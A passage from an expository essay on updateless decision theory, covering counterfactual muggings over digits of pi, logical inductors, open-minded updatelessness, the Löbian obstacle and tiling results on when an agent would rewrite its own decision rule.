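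He accepts that this is a real trade-off. A slower f lets the agent accept muggings over easier digits, but the agent then takes longer to settle on reasonable policies and has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

Sometimes the early market's probabilities must even leave open whether the agent exists. In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but never existing would be worse for it. If the market's probabilities still leave the agent's existence open, using them to choose will lead to planting. But if the deductive process includes facts about the agent from the start, the market may contain too much information before it can be used to choose.

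A short search for proofs probably can't replace the early market. A comment under *Predictable Exploration* considers a predictor that can prove what the agent will do only if the agent decides quickly. The agent would have to decide early enough to be predictable, but late enough to have proved that the predictor is reliable. The commenter thinks it very unlikely that any moment satisfies both conditions. A logical inductor is more likely to have such a moment, because it can learn to trust the predictor without a proof.

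In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier market, from day f(f(n)), could decide how to use the day-f(n) market. If f is the base-2 logarithm and n is about a million, a market with only four traders would make that decision. Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, replied that adding stages gives more protection against learning too much but makes the first stage's decisions sillier. He argued that the problem has no general solution, because an agent could choose the right moment only if it already knew which information to use or happened to have the right prior.

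### Averaging over many muggings

Earlier in 2017, Demski proposed a substitute for updatelessness in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. The proposal assumes that the problem of untaken actions has already been solved and that there is a theory of logical counterfactuals that correctly gives the utility the agent would have received with a different strategy.

The agent places its decision in an infinite sequence of similar problems. For each strategy on a finite list, it calculates the average utility that the strategy would have earned so far. It changes strategy only if another strategy's average exceeds its current strategy's average by more than a margin ε, which keeps it from switching back and forth forever.

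Suppose Omega runs the $10,000 mugging on the first ten decimal digits of pi, which are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5. Seven are odd and three are even, so always paying earns $70,000 − $300 = $69,700, or $6,970 per round, while refusing earns nothing. The agent therefore pays, even if it knows the current digit is even.

Demski proves that the agent's average utility converges to within ε of the best strategy's if every strategy's average utility converges and early mistakes eventually stop mattering. If even one early decision has a permanent effect, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent ignores that effect when it chooses.

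The result also depends on the chosen sequence. If it includes only the rounds with even digits, paying loses $100 every time and the agent refuses, even though the request is the same. Demski notes that the sequence plays a role like the prior's in UDT, and suggests choosing the broader sequence when in doubt. He later preferred policy selection to similar methods, partly because it doesn't require an arbitrary sequence.

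### What the predictor has to imagine

*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that agents shouldn't try to be fully updateless about mathematics. It returns to the universal inductor that can predict pi, and considers a mugging in which Omega asks for $1 if a digit of pi is 0 and pays $2 if it is 1. If the agent is almost sure that the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth nearly $2, so the agent adopts it. If it is almost sure that the digit is 0, it refuses. According to the post, this is the best outcome, because the agent gets the $2 when the digit is 1 and loses nothing when it is 0.

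But this works only if Omega leaves the agent's prior alone when it imagines a different digit. If Omega also changes the prior to favor 0, it will predict that the agent refuses and will pay nothing. The post argues that there is no clean way to make that change. Some of the inductor's traders compute pi by standard methods, others by encrypted calculations or random sampling, and others by methods nobody has invented yet. To change all their results, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics.

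Omega could still change only the calculations that it recognizes. Suppose the true digit is 1, and two inductors know it. In the first, most of the traders compute the digit in ways that Omega can't recognize. When Omega imagines that the digit is 0, this inductor still believes it is 1, so Omega predicts that it would pay and rewards it. In the second, Omega recognizes the calculations and changes them, so it predicts that the inductor would refuse and gives it nothing. Both inductors have the same belief about the real digit, but only the first gets the money, because of how it computes the digit. *Doubts about Updatelessness* therefore calls the problem unfair, and concludes that it has more to do with controlling the predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds.

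This is a good objection to any version that doesn't specify what Omega changes. It is weaker against Garrabrant's original problem, which specifies that the predictor gives the agent a false value of the bit. But if the bit is a digit of pi that the agent can compute, the agent may notice that the value is false. It could then infer that it is inside the prediction and agree to pay, since paying there costs nothing.

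The post also argues that an agent should learn a lot before it commits. Suppose an auxiliary bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the bit that decides the $2-for-$1 mugging matches it 75% of the time. An agent that ignores the auxiliary bit and always pays expects 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it looks first and pays only when the auxiliary bit is 1, it expects

0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

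This assumes that Omega keeps the auxiliary bit the same when it imagines the other outcome. If Omega instead sets the auxiliary bit to 0 whenever it imagines a 0, it predicts that the agent would refuse, so Omega never pays. The agent still pays $1 when the auxiliary bit is 1 and the deciding bit is 0, so it loses 12.5 cents on average. The agent should therefore learn everything that the predictor will hold fixed before choosing a policy. This requires the agent to know in advance what the predictor will hold fixed. The proof also uses ordinary probability, so it doesn't quite cover logical inductors.

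### Learning or commitment

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that some trade-off between learning and commitment is unavoidable. An agent that might face a mugging over the trillionth digit of pi has a reason not to let its actions depend on that digit. But knowing the digit could help in other situations, and the same is true of every other fact the agent could learn. If the agent knew that the digit would otherwise matter only in a television quiz, it could plan to compute the digit during the quiz and forget it afterwards, but usually it can't foresee where a fact will be useful.

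Soto objects to the suggestion that an agent learn everything and then decide what to use. If this decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the agent has already lost the benefit of commitment. If it doesn't, the agent is still choosing from its earlier, less informed state.

The same trade-off arises in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who watches the other and swerves when necessary avoids a crash, but an opponent who knows this will drive straight. A driver might therefore commit to going straight before thinking much about the opponent, because thinking further could give them a reason to swerve. If both drivers do this, they crash.

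Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent can still learn. It responds to information in the way its past self would have wanted, so it has no reason to fear information. Soto agreed but said the trade-off remains. The agent still has to decide from its prior how much its later actions should depend on what it learns, and agents with different priors may make conflicting commitments.

Another reader proposed updating on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay after a coin toss but refuse after computing a digit of pi, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The reader accepted the resulting losses because muggings over mathematical facts seem rare. Soto doubted there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, and argued that bargaining can create equivalent situations. The reader thought the bargaining examples mostly show that updatelessness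 about mathematics does harm.

The reader's proposal seems a reasonable compromise for an agent that rarely faces such muggings. To follow it, an agent with a logical inductor would have to track which published sentences are theorems and which are observations.

An agent that follows sophisticated choice, a standard philosophical theory of planning, can refuse to pay without being inconsistent. It foresees that it won't pay after tails and plans accordingly, so it never abandons a plan. But one commenter noted that it would still turn itself into an agent that pays if it could do so before learning the result.

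### Priors that can change

More recent proposals let the prior change in some ways. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that have failed to think of some possibilities. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include that possibility and reconsiders its commitments.

For example, an agent might commit to paying Omega before it has thought of the predictor that rewards people who refuse. If it then thinks of that predictor and gives it a probability of 0.5 in the revised prior, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000. The agent therefore drops its commitment, although it still gives each side of the coin a probability of 1/2. Learning that a digit of pi is even seems different, because the agent had already considered that possibility.

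*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a 2024 post by Demski, starts with a mugger who comes back every week and uses the same coin toss. An ordinary UDT agent keeps paying because its prior still gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. At $100 a week, it pays $5,200 a year over a single toss it knows it lost. The wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, describes the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

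Soto thinks open-mindedness helps an agent choose better partial commitments but doesn't remove the trade-off. One defender replied that if the agent knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would be harmful, following the theory can lead it to stop. If the agent knows of no such reason, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good.

Others have looked for conditions under which updateless choice works. Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning with incomplete models, handles counterfactual mugging and similar problems. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, March 2024) began a series of posts that adapts UDT to agents with limited computing power and includes an algorithm. A month earlier, Soto had described unpublished results by Diffractor in which updateless policies are not that hard to compute and do well in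 the long run. These results assume there isn't too much information an agent would be better off not learning, so they may not cover an agent that often faces muggings over facts it can compute.

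## Whether the agent would rewrite its own decision rule

Before the coin toss, an agent that will refuse to pay Omega would choose to turn itself into one that pays, so following its decision rule would lead it to replace that rule. An updateless agent already does what its earlier self would have wanted, so it should have no reason to rewrite itself. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport knew of no published proof of this when they wrote *Understanding Trust* in March 2025.

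The wiki entry *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. Researchers call this tiling because the design repeats over time, like tiles across a floor. The first agent needs some reason to trust that the later ones will keep to its goals. In early work, researchers looked for that reason in proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

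Suppose an agent may open a door only if it can prove in PA that opening it is safe. Each door has a claim about numbers printed on it, and opening the door is safe exactly when the claim is true. The agent wants to leave tomorrow's doors to a successor that follows the same rule, and it must first prove that this is safe too. It doesn't know what tomorrow's claims will be, so it has to argue in general:

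1. If the successor opens a door, it has found a PA proof of the claim C on that door.
2. If PA proves C, then C is true.
3. So the door is safe.

Step 1 only describes the successor's program. Most people who trust PA would accept step 2, but the agent has to prove it in PA. By Löb's theorem, which also made the proof-based agent fail in the 5 and 10 problem, PA proves "if PA proves C, then C is true" only if PA proves C itself. If the agent could prove step 2 for every claim, PA would prove every claim, including 1 = 2.

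The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory like PA can't prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves C, then C is true", and add "not C" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA doesn't prove C. But PA doesn't prove C exactly when adding "not C" to its axioms causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. It must then be inconsistent, so PA proves C.

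Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle for self-modifying agents in 2013. A stronger theory only postpones it. An agent that uses PA plus the principle "whatever PA proves is true" can take step 2 for a successor that uses plain PA, but not for one that uses the agent's own stronger theory. An agent whose theory adds ten such principles to PA, each stating that the theory before it proves only truths, could build a chain of ten successors, each with a weaker theory than its builder's, and the last would use plain PA.

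A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a less technical guide to the 2013 paper, proposed a simpler argument. The agent would show only that its successor will never act without a proof of safety and will impose the same restriction on any agent it builds. The commenter worried that such agents could never improve their logic. A more basic problem is that the argument shows only that the successor will have proved its actions safe. The agent still needs step 2 to conclude that they are safe.

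### Trust between two moments of one agent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also set out the Vingean principle, which requires a tiling result to allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. The agent has to trust the successor because of how it chooses. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that probabilities could supply this trust. A logical inductor does trust its later prices in the limited sense of the self-trust theorem. (It doesn't escape Löb's theorem altogether, since the theorem still applies to anything the agent proves, as in Troll Bridge.)

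Armstrong didn't prove that any agent tiles. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport tried to prove this for agents that maximize expected utility. They want to know when an AI system would leave its own safeguards in place, but they call their results mathematical sketches and say that practical advice is a long way off.

In this setup, a policy is a table that gives one action for each possible observation, and the agent's memory counts as part of the observation. A self-modifying action also overwrites other entries in the table. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from the outside but overwrites nothing, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. An agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that version. A set of properties tiles if the agent's earlier versions trust its later ones.

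The easiest case is an updateless agent that picks its whole table at once. Any policy with self-modifying actions can be turned into one without them by replacing each such action with its double and writing in the entries it would have forced. The new policy behaves the same way, so if payoffs depend only on behavior, the two are equally good and the agent never strictly prefers the policy that modifies it. Demski and his coauthors don't find this satisfying, because the agent makes only one choice and has no later self to trust. They also think nobody could build a powerful agent that settles every reply in one big computation.

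They therefore turned to Wei Dai's original version of updateless decision theory, UDT 1.0, which fills in one entry at a time. When it observes o, the agent takes the action a with the highest

E(utility given that the agent does a when it observes o),

and it still calculates this from its prior. Dai found that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between, though it knows each time which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to pressing red the other time, red is worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 and green is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1, so it presses red.

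Now suppose the agent has a third option at the first press, which is to press green and also fix its second press as green. This is worth $10, so the agent strictly prefers to modify itself. Any tiling theorem for this version has to rule out such cases. One way is to assume that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good by itself. The proof then takes a few lines, but Demski and his coauthors object that the agent's trust in itself comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

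### The theorem and its five assumptions

Their main theorem replaces that assumption with weaker ones. It states that, for every self-modifying action m available at an observation o,

E(utility given m at o) ≤ the highest E(utility given a at o) among actions a that don't modify the agent.

The two-button example illustrates the assumptions. Let m be "press green and fix the second press as green", and suppose that this time the agent does not expect to press red.

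1. Limited self-modification: m changes the agent's reply to exactly one other observation, and the reply it fixes is not itself a self-modification.
2. Fine-grained fairness: m is worth exactly as much as pressing green now and then pressing green again without any rewiring, which is $10. This would fail if the experimenter fined agents for rewiring themselves.
3. Faith in joint argmax: suppose the agent knows only that its second press will be the one that belongs to the best pair of presses. Its best first press must then be worth at least as much to it as the best pair, $10. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.)
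4. Action coordination: the agent is certain that the second press that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair. This fails for the agent that expects to press red.
5. Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that its second press will be whichever one looks best by itself.

The proof starts with fairness, which implies that m is worth the same as a certain pair of ordinary presses. That pair can't be worth more than the best pair. The third assumption implies that some ordinary first press is worth at least that much if the second press belongs to the best pair. The fourth implies that the second press belongs to the best pair if it looks best by itself, and the fifth implies that the agent will make that press anyway. So an ordinary first press is already worth at least as much as m, even if the agent doesn't know that its second press will be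 green.

Limited self-modification only restricts the available actions, but the other four assumptions all use logical omniscience to some degree:

- Fairness is mostly an assumption about the world. But the theorem also needs the agent's two estimates to be exactly equal, so the agent must have noticed that the two descriptions come to the same thing.
- Action coordination gives probability 1 to a claim about which actions maximize certain expectations. The agent's own probabilities determine those expectations, so this is a mathematical claim, and a limited agent may not have worked it out.
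- Knowledge of the procedure is easier, because an agent can read its own program. A program with limited time would only approximate the maximum, though, and the assumption refers to the exact one.
- Faith in joint argmax demands the most. Demski and his coauthors compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

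The last three also contain nested expectations, so they need probabilities for statements about those same probabilities, like the uncomputable ones in the 2013 work on probabilistic reflection.

The theorem also allows ties. Pressing green is worth $10 whether or not the agent also fixes its second press, so it could do either. It is reflectively consistent, since it sees no gain in changing itself, but it isn't reflectively stable. The agent's trust in its later choices doesn't have to be deserved either. The third assumption sets only a minimum, so an agent can satisfy it by overrating those choices, and will then leave itself unchanged because of that mistake.

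### When the agent's estimates are still moving

Suppose the agent has thought about the buttons only briefly, and gives a probability of 0.95 to its second press being green. Pressing green is then worth $9.50 to it, while pressing green and also fixing the second press is worth $10, so self-modification appears to gain 50 cents. If the agent would have pressed green the second time anyway, the whole gain comes from its error in predicting itself. After more thought it might raise the probability to 0.99, and the apparent gain would fall to 10 cents. But if rewiring is free and the agent acts on its first estimate, it will rewire itself before doing that further thinking.

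Further thought can also be a reason to leave a choice open. Suppose a single press pays $10 for the right color, and the parity of a digit of pi determines which color is right. The agent can't compute the digit today but will have time to before the press. Committing to a color today is worth $5. Leaving the choice open is worth nearly $10 if the agent expects its later calculation to be right, but only $4 if it gives the calculation a 40% chance of being right. Whether the agent rewrites itself therefore depends on how much it trusts its later beliefs.

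An updateless agent faces a further difficulty because a logical inductor's early prices make a poor prior. Demski and his coauthors want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever doing so benefits it. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails. The coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses.

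If Omega keeps the practice tosses fixed when it imagines the other outcome, the agent should pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11, or about 0.909. It should therefore pay after eight heads in eight tosses, when the probability is 0.9, but refuse after ten heads in ten, when it is 11/12, or about 0.917. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay even after ten heads. An ordinary updateless agent gets both versions right. Demski and his coauthors don't yet know how to get the same behavior from an agent that learns by calculating.

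Part of the trouble is that a calculation isn't an observation from a list that the agent has in advance. They propose to count the agent's entire list of prices as its observation, so that a policy gives an action for every possible price list. But a logical inductor prices only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence that writes out a whole price list is too long to be one of them. In unpublished work, Eisenstat assigned probabilities to these long sentences under rules that include the following:

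- The probability of φ given "tomorrow's price list is Q" equals the price of φ in Q.
- Today's price of φ equals the average of its prices in tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by the probability of each list.

Each day's price change then amounts to conditioning on a sentence about the new prices, much as in the Bayesian reply to Jeffrey. The result is called a Bayesian logical inductor.

These rules still let the reasoner be certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. It would then have given probability 0 to any change in the prices. Demski and his coauthors therefore think the long sentences need further conditions. They conjecture that some set of conditions would give a tiling theorem for limited agents, but they don't have one.

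### A claim about the long-run average

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed note from 2026, claims to remove omniscience from the 2025 theorem. It shows that if faith in joint argmax fails by at most ε, the apparent gain from self-modification is at most ε, because the other steps of the proof don't enlarge the error. In the first example, ε is 50 cents. Errors about coordination and about the agent's own procedure add similar terms to the bound. The note then repeats the problem over infinitely many rounds and has a BRIA make the choices, using probabilities from a Bayesian logical inductor. For each pair of actions, one hypothesis recommends the pair and promises slightly less than the pair is worth. The BRIA has to match the best of these promises in the long run, so its average shortfall from the best pair goes to 0. According to the note, the average apparent gain from self-modification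 also goes to 0.

The claim keeps the assumptions of fairness and limited self-modification. It also requires the following:

- The same problem repeats forever, and each pair of actions has a fixed average reward.
- In the long run, the agent's probabilities are right about the comparisons that its choice depends on.
- The agent either tries every pair infinitely often, in a shrinking share of rounds, or faces payoffs with a special structure. In the main version of that structure, one first action is best whatever the second action is, and the agent's beliefs about one choice don't depend on the other.

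The two buttons lack the special structure, because red is the better first press if the second press is red. That version of the result also assumes that the first action with the highest true value isn't self-modifying. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since it leaves only the agent's estimation errors to address. The version with endless exploration avoids the assumption, and the agent can explore without modifying itself. By fairness, it can learn the value of m by pressing green twice.

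Even if the proofs are correct, the result doesn't cover an agent that thinks between its two choices. In each round, the note's agent picks both actions from the same table of estimates, with no new calculations before the second choice. Demski and his coauthors' objection to choosing a whole policy at once therefore seems to apply here too.

A guarantee about the average is also of little use for a change that the agent can make only once. Suppose the apparent gain from self-modification is $1 in round 1, 50 cents in round 2, 33 cents in round 3, and so on. After a million rounds, the average is about a thousandth of a cent, and it keeps falling toward 0. But the gain is positive in every round, so an agent that acts on any strict preference would rewrite itself in round 1. A 40-cent cost for rewriting would not prevent this, although it would protect an agent that reached round 3 unchanged.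 An apparent gain above the cost could also recur forever, in rarer and rarer rounds, without affecting the long-run average, just as a BRIA's other mistakes can. The agent needs a bound on the error in the round when it could make the change, and the note doesn't give one.

Exploration doesn't help with a permanent change either. *Tiling Without Omniscience* concedes that an agent with only one round can't use it. Demski and his coauthors add that an agent can't learn how good a permanent self-modification is, because at any finite time it has seen only part of the consequences. Limited self-modification excludes such changes anyway, because it lets the agent fix only one later reply, and replacing the decision rule in an endless problem could change infinitely many replies.

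A successor may also have its own logical inductor, but the note's proof requires a single set of prices. If the agent prices a claim at 10 cents and its successor prices it at 40, the agent expects to gain by overruling the successor's bets on it. The note leaves this case open but suggests borrowing a communication mechanism from Demski's manuscript *Communication & Trust* (September 2025). The agent would then tell its successor which comparisons it has to get right, instead of trying to predict what the successor will do.
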